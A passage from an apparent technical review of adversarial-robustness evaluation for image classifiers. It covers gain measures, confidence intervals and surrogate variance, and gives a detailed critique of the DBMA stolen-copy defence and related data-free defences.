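p is the undefended network's clean accuracy, γ the clean accuracy lost to the defence, and α the attack success rate on pictures the defended model first labels correctly. (p − γ)(1 − α) is then the accuracy under attack over all pictures, and δ is the total fall from an undefended network in peacetime to a defended one under attack. For BUZz-8 on CIFAR-10, Mahmood and colleagues report γ = 0.17 and α = 0.07, which with p = 0.93 gives δ = 0.93 − 0.76 × 0.93, or about 0.22.

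Djilani and colleagues prefer a success rate because accuracy under attack depends on a model's clean accuracy as well as its resistance. A success rate therefore suits a researcher who wants to isolate resistance. The owner of a classifier should prefer accuracy under attack, measured over all pictures, because it counts both the model's ordinary errors and those caused by an attack.

### One result in several measures

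The table applies these measures to BUZz-8 on CIFAR-10, under untargeted MIM and with all the training data in the attacker's hands.

| Measure | Undefended | BUZz-8 | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.78% | 75.65% | −17.1 | −18% |
| Accuracy under attack, initially correct pictures | 25.9% | 92.6% | +66.7 | +258% |
| Attack success rate, initially correct pictures | 74.1% | 7.4% | −66.7 | −90% |
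| Accuracy under attack, all pictures | 24.03% | 70.05% | +46.0 | +192% |
| δ | 68.75 | 22.73 | −46.0 | −67% |

One experiment can thus give a gain of 46, 67, 192 or 258, depending on the measure. Counting all pictures reduces the gain by about 21 points because BUZz-8 fails on nearly a quarter of clean pictures. It also reduces the gain of The Odds are Odd on CIFAR-10 from 31.9 to 17.2 points, and that of the best Barrage of Random Transforms on Fashion-MNIST from 30.6 to 22.2. When all pictures are counted, eight of the nine defences gain less than 25 points under this attack on each dataset.

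Relative changes are the easiest to misread. Mahmood and his co-authors call A a "percent increase", although their formula gives percentage points. A rise from 1% to 3% is an increase of 200% but only 2 points. Most pictures still fool the classifier. If the undefended network scores zero, as ordinary networks do under AutoAttack, the relative gain is undefined, because it would require dividing by zero.

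None of these measures settles whether the defence is worth its cost, because that depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a share q of incoming pictures comes from attackers and every error costs the same. BUZz-8 loses 17.1 points on the clean pictures and gains 46.0 on the others, so it breaks even when

17.1 × (1 − q) = 46.0 × q

or q ≈ 27%. A version with two networks, BUZz-2, gains 39.9 points over all pictures and loses only 7.7 points of clean accuracy, so it breaks even at about 16%. The eight-network version overtakes it only if attackers send more than about 61% of the pictures, even though its gain is larger. The assumption of equal costs is a strong one. A wrong answer from a malware scanner can do far more damage than a false alarm, and a person could check the pictures that the defence flags.

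### A difference between two upper bounds

Like any accuracy under attack, D and V are upper bounds. Let d and v be the accuracies under the best possible attack within the same rules, and let s and t be the amounts by which the measured figures exceed them. Then D = d + s and V = v + t, so

A = (d − v) + (s − t)

The true gain is d − v. Neither s nor t can be negative, but their difference can be positive or negative, so the measured gain can be larger or smaller than the true gain.

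For example, suppose D is 70% and V is 24%, for a gain of 46 points. If a better attack lowered the defended model to 20% and the baseline to 10%, the true gain would be 10 points. If it left the defended model at 70% and lowered the baseline to zero, the true gain would be 70 points. From D and V alone, we can conclude only that the true gain is between −24 and +70 points.

Even when both models face the same attack, s and t often don't cancel, because many defences make that attack less effective while leaving other adversarial examples in place. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between a model's measured and true risk its "obscurity" to the attack. In their reproduction of its original test, PixelDefend, a purifier, scored 75% on CIFAR-10, a gain of 28 points over the 47% for Mądry's earlier adversarially trained network. Their stronger attack reduced PixelDefend's score to under 10%,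 more than 34 points below the 44.04% that AutoAttack later measured for the adversarially trained network.

In the nine-defence study, testing against a weak attacker can overstate or understate a defence's gain. Error correcting codes gain 14.0 points against an attacker with 1% of the data but lose 18.3 against one with 25%. BUZz-8 gains 20.0 points against the weaker attacker and 66.7 against the strongest. Changing only the surrogate can also alter the verdict on a defence. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* reports that its attack beat the best earlier one by 7 to 10 points, which is about as large as ComDefend's whole gain.

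A tester with the defended model's weights can sometimes obtain a lower bound on the true gain. If a mathematical certificate guarantees an accuracy of at least C within the budget, the true gain is at least C − V. This bound may be negative, but unlike A, it can't overstate the gain.

### How much of the gain is luck?

Even for a fixed attack, a gain measured on a sample of pictures differs somewhat from the gain on all pictures of that kind. The tester should compare the two models picture by picture. Let b be the share of pictures that only the defended model gets right and c the share that only the baseline gets right. The gain is b − c, and its standard error on n pictures is

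SE = √( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gain. Suppose D is 55% and V is 54% on the same 10,000 test pictures, with b = 3% and c = 2%. The standard error is then 0.22 points, and the interval is about 0.6 to 1.4 points. Treating the two accuracies as results from separate samples would give a standard error of 0.70 points and an interval from −0.4 to 2.4, which includes zero. Pairing narrows the interval because most pictures are easy for both models or hard for both, and those pictures add nothing to the difference.

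*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends paired comparisons for the same reason and describes the paired bootstrap, which needs no formula. The tester draws 10,000 pictures at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and computes the gain on them. The tester repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the gains form the interval. McNemar's test, which *Safety Game* (2025) uses to compare methods for language models, considers only the pictures that exactly one of the two models gets right. In the example, one model alone is right on 300 pictures and the other alone on 200, a split that would almost never occur by chance if the models were equally accurate.

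With 10,000 pictures, sampling error is at most about 2 points either way. For a gain of 38.98 points, the figure reported for the stolen-copy defence in the next section, it would be at most 1.8. The error is larger with smaller samples. In the published version, Mahmood and colleagues used 1,000 clean pictures per defence to compare the adaptive and pure attacks. At that size, the gain on CIFAR-10 would be 66.7 ± 3.2 points for BUZz-8 and −1.0 ± 3.8 for the Distribution Classifier. The second interval is compatible with a small benefit or a small harm. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), a study of language models with 150 paired questions, likewise notes that "no significant difference" in its own results leaves open every value inside the interval.

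A study with many comparisons also produces some apparent gains by chance. Testing nine defences against twelve attacks gives 108 measured gains per dataset. If no defence had any effect, about five of those gains would fall outside their 95% intervals.

#### Variation between surrogates

These intervals treat the surrogate as fixed. Retraining it from different random weights would change both D and V, and testing more pictures would not reduce that variation.

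In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) tested how much initial weights matter by training 102 CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in those weights. They used two as surrogates and 100 as targets. From each surrogate, they made 100 altered versions of each of 100 pictures, matching the attack settings across surrogates, and checked which ones fooled each target. The two surrogates gave the same outcome in 80% of cases, but many of these were shared failures. When the researchers excluded examples that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27%.

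If the surrogates disagree on 20% of outcomes, their overall success rates could differ by anything from 0 to 20 points, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel. The experiment shows that individual results depend heavily on the surrogate, but it is weaker evidence that average success rates do. Its examples also lie very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, so results for PGD examples that use the whole perturbation budget probably vary less between surrogates.

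In the nine-defence study, V fell by 13.3 points between the attackers with 75% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training data, while D changed by less than 3 points for every defence in the first table. Because every gain subtracts the same V, all nine gains rose by 10 to 15 points. The extra data may have helped only against the undefended network, or that network's surrogate at 100% may have been unusually good by chance, which would have inflated every gain. With only one surrogate per target, the results cannot show which explanation is right.

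Training several surrogates for each model makes the measured gain more precise. If accuracy under attack varies between surrogates with a standard deviation of 3 points for both models, a gain measured with one surrogate per model has a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points, not counting sampling error. With five surrogates per model, the standard error falls to 1.9 points. Testers should report both the average and the lowest accuracy for each model, since a real attacker can also train five surrogates and use the most effective one.

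Retraining the defended model adds further variation. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (2023) partly addresses this by applying a t-test to AutoAttack accuracies from several training set-ups, with and without its method. The improvement was significant, but the test treated the two groups as independent, although each result with the method has a matching result without it. A paired test would have suited the data better because, as when two models are compared on the same images, it accounts for the variation that matched results share.

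## How does a defence built from a stolen copy work, and what gains did it report?

*Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2022) describes DBMA, a defence built using model stealing. The team presented it in 2024 at a workshop of CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. The defender can query the classifier but has neither its weights nor its training data. A company that trained its own classifier would have both, so the method mainly suits a firm that builds a product on somebody else's classifier.

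DBMA cleans each picture before passing it to the classifier. The defender prepares it in four steps:

1. Steal a copy of the classifier and keep the synthetic pictures made along the way.
2. Use these pictures to decide how much fine detail a filter should remove.
3. Train a second network to repair the filtered pictures.
4. Put the filter and the repair network in front of the classifier, which stays unchanged.

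For the first step, Nayak and colleagues use Black-Box Ripper, the evolutionary search described earlier, and train a ResNet-18 as the defender's surrogate. They attack the surrogate to turn the synthetic pictures into adversarial examples. They also use it to train the repair network, because that training needs gradients through a classifier and the original classifier does not provide them.

A simpler idea would be to train the stolen copy on adversarial examples and use it in place of the original. *DataFreeShield* (2024), another data-free defence, includes a version of this among its baselines, adapting DFME so that the copy learns from adversarial versions of the generated pictures. On CIFAR-10, the three resulting networks had accuracies of 10% to 14% on clean images and less than 0.1% under AutoAttack. DFME was not designed for this, so a better adaptation may exist, but the result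 suggests why a defender might prefer to keep the original classifier.

### The wavelet filter

A wavelet transform rewrites a picture as averages and differences. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, works on blocks of four neighbouring values. Suppose a block has 120 and 124 in its top row and 60 and 64 in its bottom row. Apart from a scaling factor, the transform replaces these values with

- the average, (120 + 124 + 60 + 64) / 4 = 92;
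- the top–bottom difference, (120 + 124 − 60 − 64) / 4 = 30;
- the left–right difference, (120 − 124 + 60 − 64) / 4 = −2;
- the diagonal difference, (120 − 124 − 60 + 64) / 4 = 0.

Sums and differences of the four numbers give back the original block, so no information is lost. For example, 92 + 30 − 2 + 0 = 120. The average is called an approximation coefficient and the three differences detail coefficients. DBMA applies the transform twice, the second time to the averages from the first. With the Haar wavelet, the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture become 192 approximation coefficients and 2,880 detail coefficients.

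The filter keeps all the approximation coefficients and the largest k% of the detail coefficients, sets the rest to zero and reverses the transform. If it keeps only the average and the top–bottom difference in the earlier block, the block becomes 122 and 122 above 62 and 62. Suppose an attacker with a budget of 8 had changed the original block to 128 and 116 above 52 and 72. Only the diagonal difference changes, from 0 to 8, so the filter removes the change and returns the same block as before. But if the attacker adds 8 to all four values, only the average changes, and the change remains because the filter always keeps the average.

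Nayak and colleagues chose this design after comparing the coefficients of clean and adversarial images. The approximation coefficients, which are the largest, changed far less relative to their size than the detail coefficients, so the researchers inferred that large detail coefficients are safer to keep than small ones. When they kept 16% of the detail coefficients and used no repair network, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.92% with the largest coefficients, 42.58% with a random selection and 31.25% with the smallest. Accuracy under a transferred AutoAttack was 34.02%, 19.77% and 12.57% respectively.

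### How much detail to keep

If the filter removes all the detail coefficients, a Haar-filtered picture consists of flat squares four pixels wide, and the classifier's clean accuracy falls to 31.19%. If it keeps too many, the attack gets through. The defender can't measure accuracy on real pictures, so Nayak and colleagues measure how often filtering changes the classifier's label on the synthetic ones. For each k from 1 to 50, the defender

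1. filters every synthetic picture and its adversarial version;
2. sends both to the classifier;
3. finds the share of each kind that receives the same label as the unaltered, unfiltered picture;
4. adds the two shares.

As k increases, the share for clean pictures keeps rising, while the share for adversarial pictures rises and then falls. The defender picks the k at which the total stops rising noticeably, which was 16 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for SVHN, the house numbers. At 16%, the Haar version of the filter would keep about 650 of a picture's 3,072 coefficients. Testing all 50 values of k takes about 100 queries per synthetic picture, in addition to those for stealing the copy. Once the defence is running, each customer's picture needs only one query.

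The rule leaves room for judgement, since "stops rising noticeably" has no fixed threshold. The algorithm in the paper's supplement uses a different rule, which picks the k with the fewest changed labels among the adversarial pictures. This second rule may give a different k because it does not count clean pictures.

### Training the repair network

The filter also removes detail that the classifier needs, so Nayak and colleagues add a U-Net, a network that shrinks a picture in several stages and then enlarges it again. Shortcuts between stages of the same size help it preserve detail. The U-Net takes a filtered picture and returns a full-sized one.

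Let x be a synthetic picture and x′ its adversarial version, and let x̄ and x̄′ be the same pictures after filtering. R is the U-Net, S gives the surrogate's logits and p its probabilities. Training minimises

L = − cos( S(R(x̄)), S(x) ) + KL( p(R(x̄′)), p(R(x̄)) ) + |R(x̄) − x| + |R(x̄′) − x|

- The cosine term rewards the U-Net if the surrogate responds to the repaired picture as it did to the original.
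- The KL term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence mentioned earlier, penalises different answers to the repaired clean picture and the repaired adversarial one.
- The last two terms add up the pixel differences between each repaired picture and the clean original.

Training updates only the U-Net and leaves the surrogate's weights fixed. The KL term makes this resemble adversarial training, except that the network being trained sits in front of the classifier. Ordinary adversarial training also keeps adapting the attack to the network as it learns, whereas here the defender crafts the adversarial examples once, on the surrogate of the undefended classifier, so the U-Net never trains on examples designed to get past it.

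### The test and its main results

The main test uses two AlexNet classifiers, one with 82.58% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and one with 94.49% on SVHN. The attacker also uses Black-Box Ripper, but steals from the whole defended system, including the filter and the U-Net. The attacker's surrogate is either a full AlexNet or a smaller version called AlexNet-half. The perturbation budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN.

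Nayak and colleagues craft adversarial examples on these surrogates with BIM, PGD and AutoAttack. PGD takes 20 steps of 2/255. BIM also takes 20 steps, but on CIFAR-10 each is 0.4/255, so a colour value changes by the full 8/255 allowed only if all 20 steps move it in the same direction.

They compare DBMA with two earlier defences that need no training data. Random Distortion over Grids (RDG) drops and displaces pixels at random. Stochastic Input Transformation (SIT) applies random changes meant to keep the picture similar to the original. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the attacker's surrogate in brackets.

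| Dataset | Defence | Clean | PGD (AlexNet-half) | AutoAttack (AlexNet-half) | PGD (AlexNet) | AutoAttack (AlexNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 82.58 | 4.53 | 11.65 | 2.19 | 8.55 |
| | SIT | 51.16 | 21.68 | 29.08 | 18.43 | 26.23 |
| | RDG | 67.58 | 18.97 | 29.64 | 14.50 | 24.01 |
| | DBMA, filter only | 77.92 | 24.55 | 34.02 | 14.04 | 21.34 |
| | DBMA | 73.77 | 42.71 | 50.63 | 31.72 | 40.56 |
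| SVHN | none | 94.49 | 44.21 | 46.79 | 38.19 | 40.16 |
| | SIT | 68.72 | 46.21 | 50.57 | 43.77 | 47.63 |
| | RDG | 92.68 | 54.62 | 58.35 | 50.29 | 53.79 |
| | DBMA, filter only | 94.21 | 55.70 | 58.47 | 49.02 | 51.49 |
| | DBMA | 90.91 | 68.60 | 71.71 | 63.12 | 66.18 |

Under AutoAttack, DBMA gains 38.98 points over the undefended network on CIFAR-10 when the attacker uses the smaller surrogate, and 32.01 when the attacker uses the larger one. On SVHN, the gains are 24.92 and 26.02 points. Compared with the better of the two rival defences, SIT and RDG, DBMA gains between 12 and 21 points. The filter alone does not consistently beat the rivals. When the attacker uses the full AlexNet, both SIT and RDG do better than the filter on CIFAR-10, and RDG does better on SVHN.

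The paper's text does not match its table on the rivals' SVHN results. According to the text, SIT loses 2 to 3 points of clean accuracy and RDG gains only 2 to 3 points. The table implies a loss of 25.8 points for SIT and shows gains of 10.4 to 13.6 points for RDG. A reader relying on the text would think RDG nearly useless, although it keeps slightly more clean accuracy on SVHN than DBMA does.

DBMA lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.81 points, so the classifier makes about one and a half times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures (26.23% instead of 17.42%). By the break-even calculation in the previous section, which counts every error equally, the defence reduces total errors on CIFAR-10 if more than about 18% of incoming pictures come from an attacker who transfers AutoAttack from AlexNet-half. For PGD and the full AlexNet, the figure is about 23%. On SVHN, where the clean loss is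 only 3.58 points, it is about 12% under AutoAttack with either surrogate. Few services are likely to face that many adversarial pictures, so the defence makes most sense where a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

### Which parts produce the gain?

Nayak and colleagues also tested the parts of the defence separately on CIFAR-10. For the last row of the table, they replaced the wavelet filter with a Fourier filter, which removes all patterns finer than a fixed scale across the whole picture.

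| In front of the classifier | Clean | AutoAttack (AlexNet-half) | AutoAttack (AlexNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 82.58% | 11.65% | 8.55% |
| wavelet filter | 77.92% | 34.02% | 21.34% |
| U-Net | 77.03% | 37.16% | 22.40% |
| wavelet filter and U-Net, without the KL term | 79.75% | 34.64% | 23.59% |
| wavelet filter and U-Net, with only the KL term | 9.82% | 8.98% | 8.98% |
| wavelet filter and U-Net, all terms | 73.77% | 50.63% | 40.56% |
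| Fourier filter and U-Net | 74.13% | 35.47% | 24.55% |

Nayak and colleagues introduce the U-Net to recover lost detail, but training it only for that purpose adds almost nothing to the filter's accuracy under attack. Adding the KL term raises accuracy under attack by 16 to 17 points but lowers clean accuracy by 6 points. The U-Net therefore seems to help mainly because it is trained on adversarial examples.

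The KL term fails when used alone, probably because a U-Net can satisfy it by returning the same picture for every input. The surrogate's predictions for clean and adversarial pictures then match perfectly, and accuracy drops to about the 10% expected from guessing. The other terms prevent this by tying the U-Net's output to the original picture.

The Fourier filter does about 15 points worse than the wavelet filter when each is followed by a U-Net. This may be because the Fourier filter treats the whole image the same way, while the wavelet filter can keep a sharp edge in one place and smooth a flat area in another. The type of wavelet matters little. The main tests use the Daubechies family, which includes the Haar wavelet, and two other families scored within 1.4 points of it under AutoAttack.

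The next table shows how the full defence performs when the filter keeps different shares of the detail coefficients.

| Detail coefficients kept | Clean | AutoAttack (AlexNet-half) | AutoAttack (AlexNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56.08% | 37.04% | 30.55% |
| 2% | 60.35% | 41.61% | 40.50% |
| 4% | 65.82% | 46.94% | 38.26% |
| 8% | 70.37% | 49.88% | 41.08% |
| 16% | 73.77% | 50.63% | 40.56% |
| 50% | 75.19% | 40.11% | 25.41% |

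The label-consistency rule led to a sensible choice here without any real pictures. Nayak and colleagues state that 16% gives the best accuracy under attack, but against the full AlexNet, 8% does slightly better under all three attacks. Differences this small may not mean much, because the attacker presumably trained a new surrogate for each row, and chance differences between surrogates could easily shift accuracy by 2 or 3 points. In the last column, for example, accuracy falls from 40.50% to 38.26% and then rises to 41.08% as the filter keeps more detail.

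### A larger classifier

AlexNet is an old design, so Nayak and colleagues repeated the test with a ResNet-34 that had 95.66% clean accuracy. They used two combinations of surrogates:

| Defender's surrogate | Attacker's surrogate | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no defence | ResNet-18 | 95.66% | 1.23% | 11.82% |
| AlexNet | ResNet-18 | 87.06% | 17.33% | 25.11% |
| no defence | AlexNet | 95.66% | 12.83% | 27.85% |
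| ResNet-18 | AlexNet | 88.40% | 44.80% | 56.65% |

The gain under AutoAttack is 28.80 points in the second combination but 13.29 in the first. The text is again more favourable than the table, giving an improvement of 17 to 23 points for the first combination when the table's figures for BIM, PGD and AutoAttack work out at 13.3 to 17.7. Both surrogates change between the combinations, so these four rows can't show which one matters more. The next section covers the tests that vary them separately.

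The defence reduces accuracy on clean pictures more for this classifier. The error rate roughly triples, from 4.34% to 12.94% in the first combination and to 11.60% in the second. In the first combination, PGD still causes errors on more than four pictures out of five. Under AutoAttack, the defence prevents as many errors as it adds only if attackers send about 39% of the pictures. These results weaken the paper's conclusion that DBMA is effective on bigger classifiers.

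### Why PGD beats AutoAttack in these tables

In all of DBMA's results, accuracy is lower under plain PGD than under AutoAttack, which is supposed to be the stronger test. On CIFAR-10, the full defence with AlexNet-half has 42.71% accuracy under PGD and 50.63% under AutoAttack. With AlexNet, it has 31.72% and 40.56%. The undefended classifier shows the same pattern, so the defence can't be the main reason.

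The likely cause is the effect described earlier: AutoAttack's software stops working on a picture, or returns it unaltered, depending on the surrogate's answer. Bărbălău and colleagues' best copy of a very similar AlexNet was 79.0% accurate. If the attacker's surrogate here was about as good, about 21% of the pictures would have reached the classifier unchanged. The undefended classifier would then get at least 3.6% of all pictures right for this reason alone (82.58 − 79.0), and more if the two models make different mistakes. The gap to explain is 7.1 points. This is an estimate, because the tables do not include the surrogates' own accuracy.

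Two other data-free defences support the explanation. In *DAD*, Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty (2022) tested a filter with examples crafted on the classifier behind it. *DataFreeShield* describes a method that retrains the classifier itself, and its tests attack the retrained classifier directly. The table shows one CIFAR-10 network for each defence.

| Defence | Budget | Model the attack runs on | Model that gets the score | PGD | AutoAttack |
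|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBMA | 8/255 | surrogate of the defended system | defended system | 42.71% | 50.63% |
| DAD, filter only | 8/255 | undefended classifier | classifier behind the filter | 39.39% | 40.25% |
| DataFreeShield | 4/255 | retrained classifier | retrained classifier | 51.13% | 43.73% |

AutoAttack is stronger than PGD on every network trained with DataFreeShield. DAD tests the same adversarial examples with and without its filter. On the undefended classifiers, AutoAttack reduces accuracy to 0% in all six combinations of network and dataset, while PGD always leaves it slightly above 0%. When the filter is added, PGD is the stronger attack in five of the six.

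DBMA's gains on CIFAR-10 are only slightly smaller under PGD than under AutoAttack, falling from 38.98 and 32.01 points to 38.18 and 29.53, because PGD also lowers the accuracy of the undefended classifier. But the defended classifier's accuracy is 8 to 9 points lower under PGD than in the paper's headline AutoAttack result. Since each accuracy figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the lower PGD figure is the better one to quote.

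### How other data-free defences were tested

The full version of DAD combines a detector with a Fourier filter. The detector is a small network that uses the classifier's logits to identify adversarial pictures. It is trained on an unrelated image collection, then adapted to the unlabelled test pictures and their adversarial versions. Pictures it flags go through the filter, whose strength DAD sets separately for each picture. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 0% to 37.37%, and clean accuracy falls by only 0.02 points because the detector lets almost all clean pictures through unfiltered.

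But the examples in this test come from a white-box attack on the bare classifier, which doesn't try to get past the detector or the filter. Uesato and colleagues criticised this kind of unequal comparison. DBMA's test is fairer in this respect, since the attacker steals from the defended system. *DAD++* (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2023) later extended the detector-and-filter method to handle cases in which the detector's output is uncertain.

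DAD did much worse when another team tested it. *DataFreeShield* reports results for it on eight medical image datasets, with two networks each. Accuracy under AutoAttack was below 10% in 13 of the 16 cases and never above 19.5%, even though the detector had been adapted on the test images, which should have helped it. Medical images differ a lot from CIFAR-10, so the original figure could still be right for CIFAR-10, but it does not carry over to these datasets.

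DataFreeShield needs the classifier's weights, so DBMA's defender could not use it. It creates synthetic images by adjusting random noise until the classifier responds to them as it would to real data, then trains the classifier on adversarial versions of these images. Its tests are the most thorough of the three. Besides AutoAttack, they include three gradient-free attacks, none stronger than PGD or AutoAttack. They also include two adaptive attacks, which changed accuracy by less than one point. PGD with an unlimited budget reduced accuracy to zero, as it should when gradients are informative.

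On SVHN at 4/255, a large network trained this way kept 62.66% accuracy under AutoAttack. DBMA reported a slightly higher 66.18% at the same budget, but against a transfer attack on a different classifier. An attacker with the weights of DBMA's whole system would probably lower its accuracy a lot, whereas the DataFreeShield figure was already measured against an attacker with that level of access.

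Choi, Jeong and colleagues propose a different data-free defence in *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They use an image generator to remove noise from each picture before classifying it. This lets them prove a guarantee against attacks, which none of the tests above can provide.

Recent defences have mostly moved away from stolen copies. *AlignFix* (Nirala, Tian and colleagues, 2025) also targets black-box attacks, but exploits differences between the features that ordinary and adversarially trained networks rely on. *FlowPure* (2025) presents a purifier based on another type of image generator and leaves black-box tests to future work. Under white-box attacks designed for the defence, every purifier it tested failed, including its own. DBMA is also a purifier, so this result is a reason to expect little from it against an attacker who has the weights.

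*AMRM-Pure* (2026) includes black-box tests of a purifier, in which the attacker knows nothing about the defence. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under Square Attack was 78.59% with the purifier and 19.15% without it. The older purifier DiffPure scored 89.15% in the same test, exactly its clean accuracy, and 90.51% under RayS, an attack that uses only labels. Accuracy above the clean figure means that RayS failed, perhaps because DiffPure's random noise changes the classifier's output from one query to the next. Such high scores may therefore reflect the attack's difficulty with randomness more than the purifier's resistance.

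## What does the result mean when attacker and defender share a strategy?

In DBMA's main test, the defender and the attacker both steal with Black-Box Ripper. Nayak and colleagues call this the most challenging scenario for the defence. How challenging it is depends on what the two sides share, and "sharing a strategy" can mean at least three things:

- Both sides use the same stealing method. DBMA's main test works this way.
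- Both sides use the same architecture for their surrogates. In the main test they don't, since the defender has a ResNet-18 and the attacker an AlexNet or AlexNet-half. A table in the supplement covers the matched case.
- The attacker knows how the defence works and optimises the adversarial examples to get past it. None of DBMA's tests includes such an attacker.

The paper does not cover the last case, although it says the attacker has access to the defence components. Access here means only that the attacker's queries pass through the filter and the U-Net. The attacker then trains an ordinary classifier on the outputs and runs standard attacks on that classifier.

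An attacker who knew that inputs were purified before reaching the classifier could add a purifier to the surrogate, and the attack might work even if the two purifiers differed. When Wang and colleagues tested eight purifiers, examples crafted through DDIM succeeded 94.2% of the time against a simple averaging filter, 82.2% against JPEG compression and 58.0% against the most resistant diffusion purifier. They did not test a wavelet filter, and their attacker, unlike DBMA's, had access to the classifier's weights. Still, the results give reason to doubt that DBMA would do as well against an informed attacker as it did in its own tests.

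Nayak and colleagues sensibly matched the attacker's stealing method to the defender's, because if the defender's were better, the gain might come from that difference instead of from the defence. They say they give the attacker their exact technique and architecture, but in the main test they match only the technique.

However, a shared strategy may help the defender. DBMA trains its U-Net on adversarial examples made on the defender's stolen copy. An attacker who steals in the same way may end up with a similar copy, and so produce examples like those the U-Net was trained on. If this familiarity helps the defender, accuracy under attack should rise when the two strategies match. If a mismatch inflates the gain, accuracy should fall.

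### Sharing an architecture

In the supplement to their paper, Nayak, Khatri and colleagues tested every combination of three surrogate architectures for the attacker and the defender. The target is always the AlexNet for CIFAR-10, and both sides steal it with Black-Box Ripper. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with averages added.

| Defender's surrogate | Attacker: AlexNet-half | Attacker: AlexNet | Attacker: ResNet-18 | Average |
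|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet-half | 47.83% | 35.37% | 26.79% | 36.7% |
| AlexNet | 48.50% | 36.93% | 28.44% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 50.63% | 40.56% | 29.48% | 40.2% |
| **Average** | 49.0% | 37.6% | 28.2% | 38.3% |

The attacker's choice of model affects average accuracy far more than the defender's. Switching the attacker's surrogate from AlexNet-half to ResNet-18 lowers average accuracy by almost 21 points, while the defender's choice changes it by less than 4.

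Sharing a strategy makes almost no difference. The three matched pairs average 38.1% and the six unmatched pairs 38.4%. Under PGD the gap is 0.2 points. The comparison is fair because each defender surrogate and each attacker surrogate appears once in the matched pairs, so a strong surrogate on either side doesn't skew the result. The U-Net doesn't seem to benefit from an attacker with a familiar architecture, and an unfamiliar one doesn't seem to inflate the gain.

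One likely reason is that the defender copies the bare classifier, before the defence exists, while the attacker copies the classifier with the filter and U-Net in front. Even with the same method and architecture, the two copies end up with different weights and probably with rather different gradients. Wang and colleagues also found that attacks can transfer poorly between networks that share an architecture. They transferred seven attacks between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, and the success rate was never above 2.2% from the ordinary to the robust network or 6.4% in the other direction.

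The main paper describes AlexNet and AlexNet-half as tough surrogates for the defender because they resemble the target. But ResNet-18, which resembles the target less, produces the strongest attacks against all three versions of the defence. Nayak and colleagues attribute this to size, arguing that larger surrogates are more accurate and so give better gradients. This is plausible, though the supplement does not list the surrogates' accuracies. A deeper network may also be better at imitating a target that now includes a U-Net.

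Some of the decline could occur because AutoAttack returns unaltered any image that the surrogate already misclassifies, and a more accurate surrogate misclassifies fewer. But PGD alters these images too, and accuracy under PGD falls just as steeply, from an average of 40.5% to 29.3% and then 20.4%. Most of the effect therefore seems real.

Each entry is a single run without error bars. If the noise in each entry had a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between matched and unmatched pairs would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, and the table could not rule out an effect of 4 points in either direction. The noise may be smaller, because adding one fixed amount for each defender and one for each attacker reproduces all nine entries to within about one point, which would be unlikely if they varied much by chance.

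The defender's small advantage from using a ResNet-18 is less certain than its appearance in all three columns suggests. Each row presumably reuses one trained U-Net, so a single lucky training run would raise the whole row.

### Sharing a stealing method

The supplement also varies the stealing method while keeping the defender's surrogate a ResNet-18 and the attacker's an AlexNet-half. DFMS-HL, described earlier, needs only the target's labels.

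| Defender's method | Attacker: Black-Box Ripper | Attacker: DFMS-HL |
|---|---|---|
| Black-Box Ripper | 50.63% | 43.05% |
| DFMS-HL | 51.00% | 40.60% |

The attacker's choice of strategy again matters more than the defender's. Average accuracy under AutoAttack falls by 9.0 points when the attacker switches to DFMS-HL and by 1.0 point when the defender does. Accuracy averages 45.6% when the two share a strategy and 47.0% when they don't. If familiarity with the attacker's strategy helped the defender, the shared-strategy average should be higher, but it is 1.4 points lower. Each entry comes from one run, so this difference is compatible with no effect.

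A further table adds DFME. The defender keeps Black-Box Ripper, and the attacker's surrogate is a full AlexNet.

| Attacker's method | AutoAttack: undefended | AutoAttack: DBMA | Gain | PGD: undefended | PGD: DBMA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 16.93% | 55.04% | +38.1 | 1.99% | 42.49% | +40.5 |
| Black-Box Ripper | 8.55% | 40.56% | +32.0 | 2.19% | 31.72% | +29.5 |
| DFMS-HL | 7.84% | 32.57% | +24.7 | 1.82% | 24.94% | +23.1 |

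When the attacker and defender both use Black-Box Ripper, DBMA scores between its results against the other two methods. It scores higher when the attacker switches to DFME and lower when the attacker switches to DFMS-HL. The supplement concludes that DBMA is robust whatever method the attacker uses. DBMA does improve on the undefended classifier in every case, but its accuracy under AutoAttack varies by more than 22 points depending on the method, and PGD still causes errors on three out of four images when the attacker uses DFMS-HL.

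DFME's weak result is surprising because its surrogate works very well against the undefended classifier under PGD. The wavelet filter may be responsible. DFME learns from how the classifier's output changes when an image is altered slightly, and a filter that discards small details could remove much of that alteration. DFMS-HL doesn't make such comparisons. If this explanation is right, part of the defence's protection works only against one way of stealing the model, and an attacker could avoid it by using another.

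The strongest of the three attackers also sees the least, so hiding the probabilities would not stop it.

The ranking of the gains depends on the attack. With an AlexNet-half as the attacker's surrogate, the gains under AutoAttack are about 39 points for Black-Box Ripper, 31 for DFMS-HL and 21 for DFME. Under PGD, DFME gives the largest gain and DFMS-HL the smallest with either surrogate. The difference may be another side effect of running AutoAttack on a surrogate, so the AutoAttack figures alone don't show that sharing a method favours the defender.

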